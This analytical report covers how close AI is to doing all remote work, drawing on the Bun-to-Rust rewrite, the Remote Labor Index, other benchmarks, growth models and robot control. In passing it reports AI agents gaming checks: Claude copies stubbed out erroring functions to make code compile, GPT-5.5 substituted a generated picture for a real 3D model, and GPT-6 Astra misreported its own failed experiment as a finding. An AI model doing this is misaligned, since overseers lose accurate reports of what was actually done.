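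*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) lets the total budget grow with the number of agents. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. On application-building tasks, token use per agent fell as the group grew to about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications, but the result suggests that simply adding agents to one project gets expensive quite soon.

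### Sixty-four copies and one engineer

A much larger group did succeed in May 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used copies of Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, from about 535,000 lines of the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in 2025, so he isn't a neutral witness. But Willison (2026) found evidence of the new version in his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool.

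The project took 11 days and would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Over the 11 days he used about 50 workflows, up to four at once with 16 copies of Claude in each. In a typical workflow, one copy wrote or repaired some code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the author's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume the code was faulty.

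About two minutes into the main translation, copies of Claude began running commands that interfered with each other's unfinished work, and Sumner had to change their instructions. Later, while trying to get the program to compile, some copies replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

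The new version eventually passed Bun's entire test suite on all six platforms, but 19 known errors got past the reviewers and the tests before the team found and fixed them. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Copies of one model could easily all miss this kind of mistake.

The clearest advantage of using 64 copies was speed. Sumner didn't try the same project with a single copy, which might have produced equally good code, but much more slowly. If all 64 had been busy throughout, one copy would have needed nearly two years to do the same work.

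Translation also suited a group unusually well because the work divided into 1,448 files, the old code showed what the new code should do, and the tests ran more than a million automatic checks. By contrast, a company designing a new kind of robot has no finished version to copy, and some faults appear only after it has built a prototype and used it for weeks.

Claude handled routine coordination, such as distributing about 16,000 compiler errors among the copies, while Sumner made the larger decisions. He chose to translate everything at once, spent three hours working out the rules with Claude before it wrote any code, and tried the process on three files before starting on the rest. For most of the 11 days he read the output and had Claude revise the workflows when something went wrong. At the end he confirmed that the tests were actually running and merged the code himself. People also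 chose how to organise each group in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, even where an agent then assigned the work.

Sumner's part was also work that a lead engineer can do from home, so a virtual worker would have to be able to do it. The copies of Claude were more like a very productive team with a human manager. One manager can apparently direct an enormous amount of programming, but would probably have to step in more often on a robot project, where the tests are slower and the goal is less clear.

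## How close AI is to doing all remote work

Sumner's project shows how much programming copies of an AI model can do under one engineer, but programming is among the kinds of remote work that AI does best. A test of how close AI is to being a virtual worker would have to sample everything else people do through a computer, such as tax advice, animation and bookkeeping. It should include tasks that last minutes, projects that last months, and some clients who are unsure what they want. To pass, the AI would have to match a top professional at all of it.

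Such a test would also have to be large. Suppose an AI completes every one of $n$ randomly chosen tasks. To be 95% confident that it can do at least a share $p$ of all such tasks, the tester needs

$$p^{\,n} \le 0.05$$

Confirming a share of 99% would take about 300 tasks without a failure, and confirming the 99.95% needed in the earlier example of 20-task jobs would take about 6,000.

Failures are much more informative than successes, because a single remote task that AI can't do is enough to show that it can't yet do all remote work. Testers still find such tasks easily, so existing tests are mainly useful for measuring how common they are.

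### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the ideal test. It uses 240 freelance projects, most of them gathered from people who sell their work on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project has a brief, the files needed to do the work and the freelancer's finished version. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, though the median was 11.5 hours and $200.

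An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Evaluators found much of the work amateurish, and over a third of the failures were incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped early.

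Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects, compared with 6 at launch, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Fable 5 has the top score on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, but Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best current model would probably do better. Because the sample is small, Fable 5's true rate on similar work could plausibly be between 12% and 21%, assuming the projects were randomly selected.

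Part of the rise probably came from more generous test conditions. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project. The Center for AI Safety later raised the limit to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave agents up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent to criticise the work, which the first revised until the second approved it or the budget ran out. These conditions are sensible for finding out what AI can do, but they make the comparison with 2025 less exact.

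Two projects illustrate the failures. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier attempts but still looked unprofessional up close, with crude prongs holding the stone. Another client wanted a bathroom redesigned. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of the new room made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no textures.

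An evaluator has to open the 3D file to catch that trick, which is one reason the Center for AI Safety still relies on people. It tried an AI judge that had agreed with human evaluators about earlier models. But the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8 it passed 18.8%, more than twice the human figure. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still track progress, but its errors are a good reason to be wary of any high score awarded by another AI.

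Even a perfect score would leave much of the threshold untested. The freelancers' prices work out to about $22 an hour, so the standard is competent freelance work, well short of the best in each field. Mazeika and colleagues covered 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and left out work that requires talking to clients or waiting a long time for the result. The projects will also become outdated as clients' needs change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were asking for new combinations of skills in AI-related projects.

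### GDPval, OSWorld 2.0 and time horizons

AI caught up with professionals some time ago on a better-known test, OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 mostly digital occupations in nine sectors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, such as preparing a sales forecast or a legal brief, and experts compared the results without knowing which came from AI. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 came close to the human standard when GDPval launched in 2025.

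Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached parity with the experts on GDPval. But the same model completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The tasks explain much of the difference. GDPval gives the model everything it needs and asks for something like a report or a spreadsheet, whereas many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require specialised design software.

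OpenAI now has GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That indicates progress, but outsiders can't easily check an internal test.

OSWorld 2.0 measures how well an AI can operate a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* lists 72.9% for Fable 5.1. These scores don't necessarily mean that Astra and Fable 5.1 finish nearly three quarters of the tasks, because partial credit would raise a score above the share of tasks finished. OpenAI uses a partial-credit measure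 for its comparison on another test of professional work, Agents' Last Exam.

Scores are lower on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9% and Fable 5.2 has 51.4%, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

METR estimates an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. These estimates, based mostly on software tasks, rose from a few minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so its figures can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

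A model with a 16-hour horizon would fail half the time even on METR's own tasks of that length, so an employer can't hand it every two-day assignment. Horizons for operating software by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, according to Epoch AI, but they seem to be growing at a similar rate of about two doublings a year. A factor of 40 to 100 is five to seven doublings, so visual computer use would be roughly three years behind.

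On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The models could finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents benchmarks. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores higher on all three to be more useful in practice, but argue that high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are too self-contained.

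### Attempts to hand over real jobs

Some researchers have tested AI on their own work instead. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI chose three tasks that he or his colleagues had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying each with the best agents he had, and estimated when AI would succeed on its first try.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Even odds of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for an economic model | Claude Code made a working site with wrong predictions and missing features | late 2027 |
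| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Claude Opus 4.5's draft had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes | mid-2028 |

The last task takes Ho about two hours of tedious copying and formatting. An AI that can write most of an economic simulation may still struggle with it.

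By October Epoch AI had turned this into a regular evaluation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) judged AI by the standards Epoch AI applies to its staff. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. They had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

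*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November, and none met the employee standard. The tasks were few and came from one research organisation, and some of the requirements reflect its own taste. But most employers have such preferences, and a new employee would have to learn them too.

AI agents have similar gaps in research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people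 had still intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

That last figure shows how much a success rate can leave out. A company might be delighted with an agent that finishes a day's work after one correction, but it would still need an employee who can tell when the agent needs correcting.

### Why high scores and failed jobs coexist

Benchmark designers usually need tasks they can grade quickly, so they favour ones with clear instructions and checkable answers. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models for a benchmark, much as a school might teach to an exam. Real jobs include a lot of work that is too hard to specify for a benchmark.

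Some of the difficulty comes from context that employees pick up on the job. Transformer noted that models did worse on GDPval in occupations that depend on relationships built over time or on inferring what people leave unsaid. Supplying more information doesn't always help. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's own designer made a simple one.

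More intelligence may not help quickly either. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but often had trouble working out what the user wanted. He thought earlier models had mostly overcome this problem.

People also get better at a job by doing it. Most benchmarks don't measure this ability in models because they give a model each task only once. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test that does, in which models repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. They showed no improvement across 30 games and scored far below expert players, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*. However, a board game is an odd substitute for office work, and the test predates the models released since September.

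Reliability matters more in a job than on a test. On a benchmark of spreadsheet and report analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five of its attempts, according to figures from OpenAI that IBTimes UK reported. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, that would correspond to

$$0.625^{1/5} \approx 0.91$$

or 91% on a single attempt. A score of 91% looks excellent on a leaderboard, but an analyst who got a different figure wrong every week would not keep the job for long. Some errors also cost much more than others. While a ChatGPT agent was working on Ho's article, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers.

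Long projects involve all these problems at once, although their length may be less of an obstacle than it once seemed. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 agents to build a prototype operating system in eight days, starting from an empty folder. The system starts up on a laptop and has its own windows, file storage and network drivers.

Mistakes in an operating system are easier to find because the agents can run it and see what breaks. When Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra to carry out a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The program had run without an error message, so only someone who doubted the result would have found the mistake. On a year-long project, an error like this could misdirect months of later work.

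### Forecasts of the threshold

The median forecasts in *AI Timelines* for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs correspond to 2027 for Kokotajlo, 2036 for Cotra and 2063 for Erdil. Kokotajlo's date now looks early, because AI would have about a year to go from failing Epoch AI's ordinary tasks to doing nearly every remote job.

Simple extrapolation gives a date only slightly later. One way to extend the Remote Labor Index is to use odds, the ratio of successes to failures, because a percentage has to slow down as it approaches 100. For an automation rate $p$, the odds are

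$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in eight months, which is about a sevenfold increase in the odds. If the odds kept rising at that pace, the rate would pass 50% about seven months after Fable 5's result and 99% after about 25 months, around the middle of 2028.

Extrapolating METR's time horizons gives nearly the same date. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that they double roughly every four months. At that rate, seven doublings would raise them from 16 hours to 2,048, about a working year, by mid-2028.

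The two calculations probably agree by coincidence. The first draws a line through two points that the testers measured with different budgets and tools. The second concerns tasks, mostly in software, that the AI would still fail half the time. Neither covers work with clients and colleagues, which the Remote Labor Index excludes and where AI may improve more slowly. The calculations do show that a low score today is weak evidence that AI is far from doing all remote work.

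Ho's forecasts for his three tasks fall between late 2027 and early 2029, but he expects to keep his job for some years after that. He argues that when AI takes over one part of a job, the difficulty moves to another part. If Claude became better at preparing questions for a podcast, Ho and his colleagues would still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-up questions during the recording. People rarely notice such tasks until AI has taken over the easier ones, so he thinks forecasts that reduce a job to a few known tasks will tend to be too early.

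Other experts expect a much longer wait. In a survey published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used a definition almost as strict as that of the virtual worker: an AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such an AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, in 2047. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to doubt the 2050 date, but the experts may still be right that the last few abilities will take far longer than the first.

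### Whether the threshold comes too late

The last few abilities matter because a virtual worker has to do everything. If $T_i$ is the date when AI can first do remote task $i$, the virtual worker arrives at

$$T_{\text{virtual worker}} = \max_i T_i$$

so the slowest task sets the date. AI research and robot design each need only some of the tasks. AI could therefore master all the remote work in either field before it became a virtual worker, and possibly years before. If so, anyone waiting for the threshold might see it only after the changes it was supposed to predict.

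AI's abilities are uneven. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in programming. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick judged Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He calls it "jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Fable 5.2 failed Epoch AI's employee standard, yet it outperformed most specialised robot-control systems on one simulated benchmark.

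Financial incentives may make automation more uneven across jobs. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) expect AI's effects to concentrate in the fields where it is most valuable, since Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many ordinary tasks. Their benchmark therefore covers areas such as chip design, hardware design and AI research, and leaves out government and real estate. A developer with the same priorities might automate engineering long before anyone automated the last few kinds of office work.

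But these valuable fields aren't easy either. When *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced the benchmark, the best model scored 12%. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the score is weak evidence about routine engineering. The failures in research are more informative. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do the engineering without producing results that the original authors would accept, and Astra misread its own failed experiment. Both tasks required judging whether a result was sound. Office jobs require the same kind of judgement, so an advance that enabled AI to judge research results well might also enable it to do many of the remaining remote tasks. In that case, the threshold would not come very late.

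AI could transform a field without being a virtual worker, if people supplied the judgement it lacked. For example, if researchers had to do a tenth of the work on each project and AI did the rest instantly, projects could go up to ten times faster.

So the objection seems right about timing, but it does much less to weaken the argument for robots and growth. An AI that could design machines, plan factories and control equipment could start on the later steps even if it couldn't do other remote jobs, such as preparing taxes. Progress in engineering and machine control is therefore a better guide to when those steps might begin than the date when AI can do every remote job.

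## What automating remote work alone would do to growth

The argument goes from virtual workers to robots because much of the world's work is physical. Its premises about robots would matter much less if virtual workers could cause explosive growth while people still did the physical work. Matthew Barnett comes close to this view in his analysis for Epoch AI of what would happen if AI automated only remote work. He thinks US output would very likely more than double and would probably rise tenfold.

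### How much work is remote

Barnett estimates that about 34% of job tasks are remote. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and checked a small random sample himself. The remote tasks are scattered across occupations, since the five most important tasks are all remote in only 13% of occupations.

The best-known earlier estimate counts whole jobs. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. They ruled out occupations with an obvious obstacle, such as daily outdoor work or operating vehicles, and counted the rest as feasible, so they describe the figure as an upper bound. For example, the 37% includes 98% of teachers, and excluding teachers would lower it by about six percentage points.

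The two percentages are similar, but Barnett's labels would classify far fewer than 37% of jobs as fully remote. He suspects that the pandemic temporarily lowered people's standards for what counts as doing a job adequately from home.

Dingel and Neiman also found that jobs that can be done remotely pay better than average and account for 46% of US wages, so a count of US tasks may understate their share of the US economy. The same count probably overstates their share of the world economy, because by the same method fewer than 25% of jobs in Mexico and Turkey can be done remotely.

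### The production function

To get from the remote share to output, Barnett uses a production function, an equation that relates the labour an economy uses to what it produces:

$$Y = A\left[\alpha R^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)N^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $R$ is the amount of remote labour and $N$ is the amount of all other labour, which is mostly physical. $A$ stands for technology, so doubling it doubles what the same workers produce. The weight $\alpha$ is the importance of remote work, which Barnett sets at 0.34. The last symbol, $\rho$, determines how easily one kind of labour can take the place of the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution:

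$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

If $\sigma$ is 4, a 1% fall in the cost of remote labour relative to physical labour leads employers to raise the ratio of remote to physical labour by about 4%. If $\sigma$ is 0, they need the two in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. The equation assumes $\sigma$ stays the same however much the mix changes.

If the elasticity is below 1, a kind of work that becomes cheap and plentiful makes up a shrinking share of the economy. Barnett's example is farming, which once made up most of the output of many societies and is now 1–2% of US GDP. If the elasticity is above 1, the share grows, as it did for British textiles after the introduction of powered looms and spinning machines.

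### The pessimistic case by hand

Barnett's pessimistic case uses an elasticity of 0.5, a value economists often use for food and other goods. He chose it because other goods are a poor replacement for food when people are hungry. An elasticity of 0.5 makes $\rho$ equal to −1. If $R$, $N$ and $A$ all start at 1, the equation becomes

$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.34}{R} + \dfrac{0.66}{N}}$$

and output also starts at 1. Now let AI supply unlimited remote labour. The term $0.34/R$ shrinks to nothing, which leaves

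$$Y = \frac{N}{0.66}$$

If office work became unlimited and free but the amount of physical labour stayed the same, output would rise to only 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times its old level. Similar reasoning in slides from Stanford GSB (2026) implies that an infinite amount of software, which is 2% of US GDP, would make the country only 2% richer.

The people who used to do the remote work can take other jobs, and Barnett assumes that about half of them do. If they were 34% of the workforce, physical workers would go from 66% of it to 83%, an increase of 26%. Output would then be

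$$Y = \frac{1.26}{0.66} \approx 1.9$$

times its old level, which is the near-doubling that Barnett reports. If all of them moved, it would be 2.3 times. The speed of the move matters as well. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, notes that the tasks left to people hold back output more when workers are slow to move into them.

### One parameter makes the difference

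Barnett's optimistic case sets the elasticity at 10 and keeps the same remote share and number of people who change jobs as before. Output then grows more than tenfold once there is 100 to 1,000 times as much remote labour. Putting other elasticities into his equation shows how much the result depends on the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the remote labour | Output with 1,000 times the remote labour |
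|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times today's | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 (Barnett's pessimistic case) | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 132 |
| 4 | 26 | 241 |
| 10 (Barnett's optimistic case) | 31 | 303 |

With 100 times as much remote labour, output would be about nine times as high if the elasticity of substitution between remote and other labour were 2 as it would be if the elasticity were 0.5. The difference between an elasticity of 4 and one of 10 hardly matters.

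### The evidence from the pandemic

Barnett expects a high elasticity mainly because of how the US economy performed in 2020. About a third of workers switched to remote work within a few months. If remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work, he argues, output should have collapsed. GDP fell by around 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that may have been because millions of people stopped working altogether. When he fitted his equation to US data since 2008, he got an elasticity of 12.9, though he warns against taking the exact figure seriously.

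But an accountant who started working from home during the pandemic was still doing accounting. The economy may have had nearly the same mix of accounting, farming and lorry driving as before, with some of it done at home. Farms, warehouses and power stations still needed people on site. To learn how well remote work can replace physical work, we would need to see what happens when physical work becomes scarce, and the most essential kinds did not become scarce. Dingel and Neiman warned in April 2020 that the two kinds of job probably depend on each other in important ways.

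Quality may also have fallen in ways that GDP didn't measure. Barnett mentions doctors who saw patients by video. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cites research showing that school districts that taught online had significantly worse results.

Barnett concedes that the figures could also mean that far more than 34% of work can be done remotely, and that people normally go to a workplace only because it makes them slightly more productive. He thinks this would not change his conclusion, since AI could then take over more of the economy. This reading does support his claim that the effect would be very large, but not the tenfold rise. Kording and Marinescu cite a finding that 60% of workers could telework at the height of the pandemic. With a remote share of 60% and an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to 4.4 times its old level. A tenfold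 rise would require a share of 75%.

### The evidence from skilled and unskilled labour

Remote jobs tend to need more education, so Barnett also uses evidence on how easily employers can substitute college-educated workers for other workers. Economists measure this with an elasticity, which they estimate from wages. If the number of college-educated workers rises by 10% relative to other workers, and their relative wage falls by 2.5%, the elasticity is 10 divided by 2.5, or 4.

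That is also the average in *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (2024), a statistical review of many such studies, which puts the lower bound at 2. But an earlier version, *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2021), came to the opposite conclusion. It collected 729 estimates with an average of 1.9 and corrected this to between 0.6 and 0.9 for the United States.

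The reversal comes from the correction for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour some results over others. The 2021 version concluded that small and insignificant elasticities were missing from the literature, so it adjusted the average downwards. Most studies estimate the inverse, $1/\sigma$, and the published version found that the literature exaggerates this inverse, so the elasticity itself should be higher. The published version deserves more weight, but neither number deserves much confidence, because the same researchers moved from below 1 to 4.

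Education is also only a rough proxy for whether a job can be done remotely. Surgeons are highly educated but have to be in the operating theatre, while many call-centre workers have no degree and could work from anywhere.

Kording and Marinescu, who model almost the same question, say this elasticity has not been measured directly. They use 0.6, the value for capital and labour in US manufacturing, because they see machines as more like the physical input and labour as more like the intelligence. With Barnett's other assumptions, this would raise output to about 2.3 times its current level. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues corrected estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour for publication bias and problems of method, which lowered the average from 0.9 to 0.3. This comparison is no closer than Barnett's, because people supply much of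 the physical work in question, but it does show that one could defend a value below his 0.5.

### From small changes to a hundredfold rise

Even a perfect estimate from past data would describe only fairly small changes in the mix of labour. When remote work gets a little cheaper, a company can replace some sales visits with video calls, or plan its deliveries more carefully so that its vans drive fewer miles. The elasticity may be well above 1 while such savings last. But once planners have found the best routes, adding more planners won't shorten them, and the vans will still need drivers.

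Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. "We kind of need actual stuff," Kording told Penn Today. Better control helps a machine or a manual worker waste less effort, but it can't push either beyond their physical limits.

Barnett's equation leaves out this effect because it keeps the elasticity constant. With an elasticity of 10, the equation implies that if every physical worker stopped working tomorrow, today's remote workers would still produce 30% of current output, even though nobody would be harvesting food or running power stations. With 100 times the remote labour, losing all physical work would reduce output only from 31 times today's level to 30. Barnett doesn't predict this, since physical labour increases in his scenario. But the example shows that an elasticity of 10 can't hold for every mix of labour, and a hundredfold rise in remote labour is itself an extreme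 change in the mix.

In that scenario, each physical worker would also have to support about 25 times as much output as today. Some of that output could need little physical work, such as software, entertainment and legal advice, but people would have to keep valuing additional amounts of it even as it became nearly free.

The history of computing gives some support to the pessimists. Kording and Marinescu point out that information technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, although computing power was getting cheaper very quickly. But those computers could do only a small part of remote work, so office workers were a bottleneck. A virtual worker would remove that bottleneck, and output might respond more than it did to computers.

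A two- to fivefold rise seems easier to defend than a tenfold one. It corresponds to an average elasticity a little below 1, which would fit an economy where substitution is easy at first and then hard.

### A single rise or continuing growth

Any of these results would make people much richer, but whether the growth is explosive depends on how quickly it happens. Barnett notes that if output doubled over ten years, growth would be just over 7% a year, and if it rose tenfold, growth would be more than 25% a year. Even the tenfold rise would be slightly below the 30% threshold.

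A smaller rise in output could pass the threshold if it happened faster. If output reached 1.9 times its old level in two years, it would grow by about 38% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* lists rapid automation as one of three routes to explosive growth, but says the resulting surge may be temporary. In the pessimistic case it would certainly be temporary, because once there is 100 times as much remote labour, another tenfold increase adds less than 1% to output, and growth falls back towards its old rate.

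With a high elasticity, output keeps growing for as long as the amount of remote labour does. But AI labour runs on computers, and Barnett estimates that ten billion digital workers would need as much computing power as roughly 250 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI. In his equation, $R$ can rise a thousandfold without using any of $N$, but in practice people would have to build the chip factories, data centres and power stations. Physical work would therefore limit growth even in the optimistic case.

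Virtual workers could also do research, which would raise $A$. Barnett leaves this out and thinks this is one reason his optimistic case may be too low. Research could keep growth going after the first rise. But in the pessimistic case, where the number of physical workers is fixed, 30% growth requires $A$, and with it the output of each physical worker, to rise by 30% a year.

Past productivity gains have come mostly from automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that 87% of the productivity growth in US private business from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. The figure is preliminary and relies partly on using ChatGPT to identify which tasks machines took over. If it is roughly right, research would have to focus largely on finding ways to automate physical work to sustain explosive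 growth.

Virtual workers could therefore give an economy a large one-time gain without any robots, and perhaps a few years of explosive growth if the change came quickly. For such growth to continue, machines would probably have to take over most physical work as well.

The labour market would give companies a strong reason to build robots. In the pessimistic case, nearly all the income from work would go to physical workers, who would earn about 2.3 times the old average wage. With an elasticity of 10 and 100 times the remote labour, their pay would rise by only about 38%. Employers would therefore gain most from replacing physical workers in the case where growth most depended on robots. According to UVA Darden, the economist Anton Korinek predicts that automating cognitive work will make physical labour more valuable and create "massive economic incentives" to advance robotics faster.

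## Whether an AI that does remote work can also control robots

Expensive physical labour would give companies a reason to buy robots, but someone or something would still have to control them. Premise 2 is that a virtual worker could learn to do this. No virtual worker exists yet, so nobody can test the premise directly. Evidence from weaker AI systems can show whether models that improve at desk work also improve at controlling robots, and how much special training they still need.

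### From desk work to machines

Binder expects that an AI with the skills remote work requires, such as predicting how objects move, will learn to operate a new machine about as quickly as a person does, within hours to months. He thinks desk work and robotics are already converging, because language models now fly drones and program robot dogs, and the training methods that worked for language also produce robots that can fold laundry.

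The comparison with people leaves out their earlier physical experience. Before the few hours of practice, someone new to an excavator has already spent decades moving a body and handling objects, and knows that wet clay sticks and a heavy load swings. An AI that has learned mostly from text, images and software may know a lot about motion without being able to produce it.

Binder could reply that remote engineers and animators rely on much of the same physical knowledge. The disagreement is then about how much extra experience an AI would need to turn that knowledge into skill. Current robots give some idea of how much, because their designers have had to supply that experience deliberately.

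### How robots plan and move

Many of the most advanced robots use one model to plan and another to move. A language model breaks a request into steps, and a second network turns camera images and the current step into positions for the joints and grippers (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, *Butter-Bench*, 2025). Companies tend to choose a small planner because it answers quickly. The planner in Figure's humanoid robots had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), far fewer than the largest models have. In 2025 Sharrock and colleagues thought that clumsy movement limited such robots more than poor planning did.

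The second network is usually a robot foundation model, a large neural network that is trained on many robot tasks and turns images and instructions into movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model of the same name from the company Physical Intelligence. About 4 billion of its 5 billion parameters come from a Google model that could already interpret pictures and text. Another 860 million form an "action expert" that produces the movements. If someone asks the robot to clean a kitchen, a separate planner chooses a small step, such as opening the fridge door. An image generator can then draw what the cameras should see when the step is complete, and π0.7 produces the movements to reach that point.

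Most of the robots in the study take 50 commands a second, which is too fast for a model this size to consider each one. π0.7 instead plans a full second of movement at once. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands before asking for a new plan, so it asks every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Ai and colleagues also trained the model to cope with delays of up to 0.24 seconds while it computes. If a cup slips just after the model has looked, the robot might not respond for as long as

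$$0.5 + 0.24 = 0.74 \text{ seconds}$$

That is about three times the average human reaction time. A robot this slow can fold a shirt but would rarely catch the cup. Hansen and Xu of Google likewise write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) that robots need more than accurate spatial reasoning and "must also think fast".

Speed seems the least serious obstacle to premise 2. Faster chips and smaller models would shorten the delay, and a virtual worker that was too slow to move a robot's fingers itself could have a faster model do it. People also move their fingers without deliberating about each one. But the faster model would still have to learn how to control the fingers.

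It gets most of it by imitation. An operator guides a robot through a task by teleoperation while a computer records the camera images and every command. Training then adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the operator's commands in the same situation:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $a_{t:t+H}$ is the next series of commands, $o_{t-T:t}$ is the robot's recent observations, and $C_t$ is the instruction. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all recordings.

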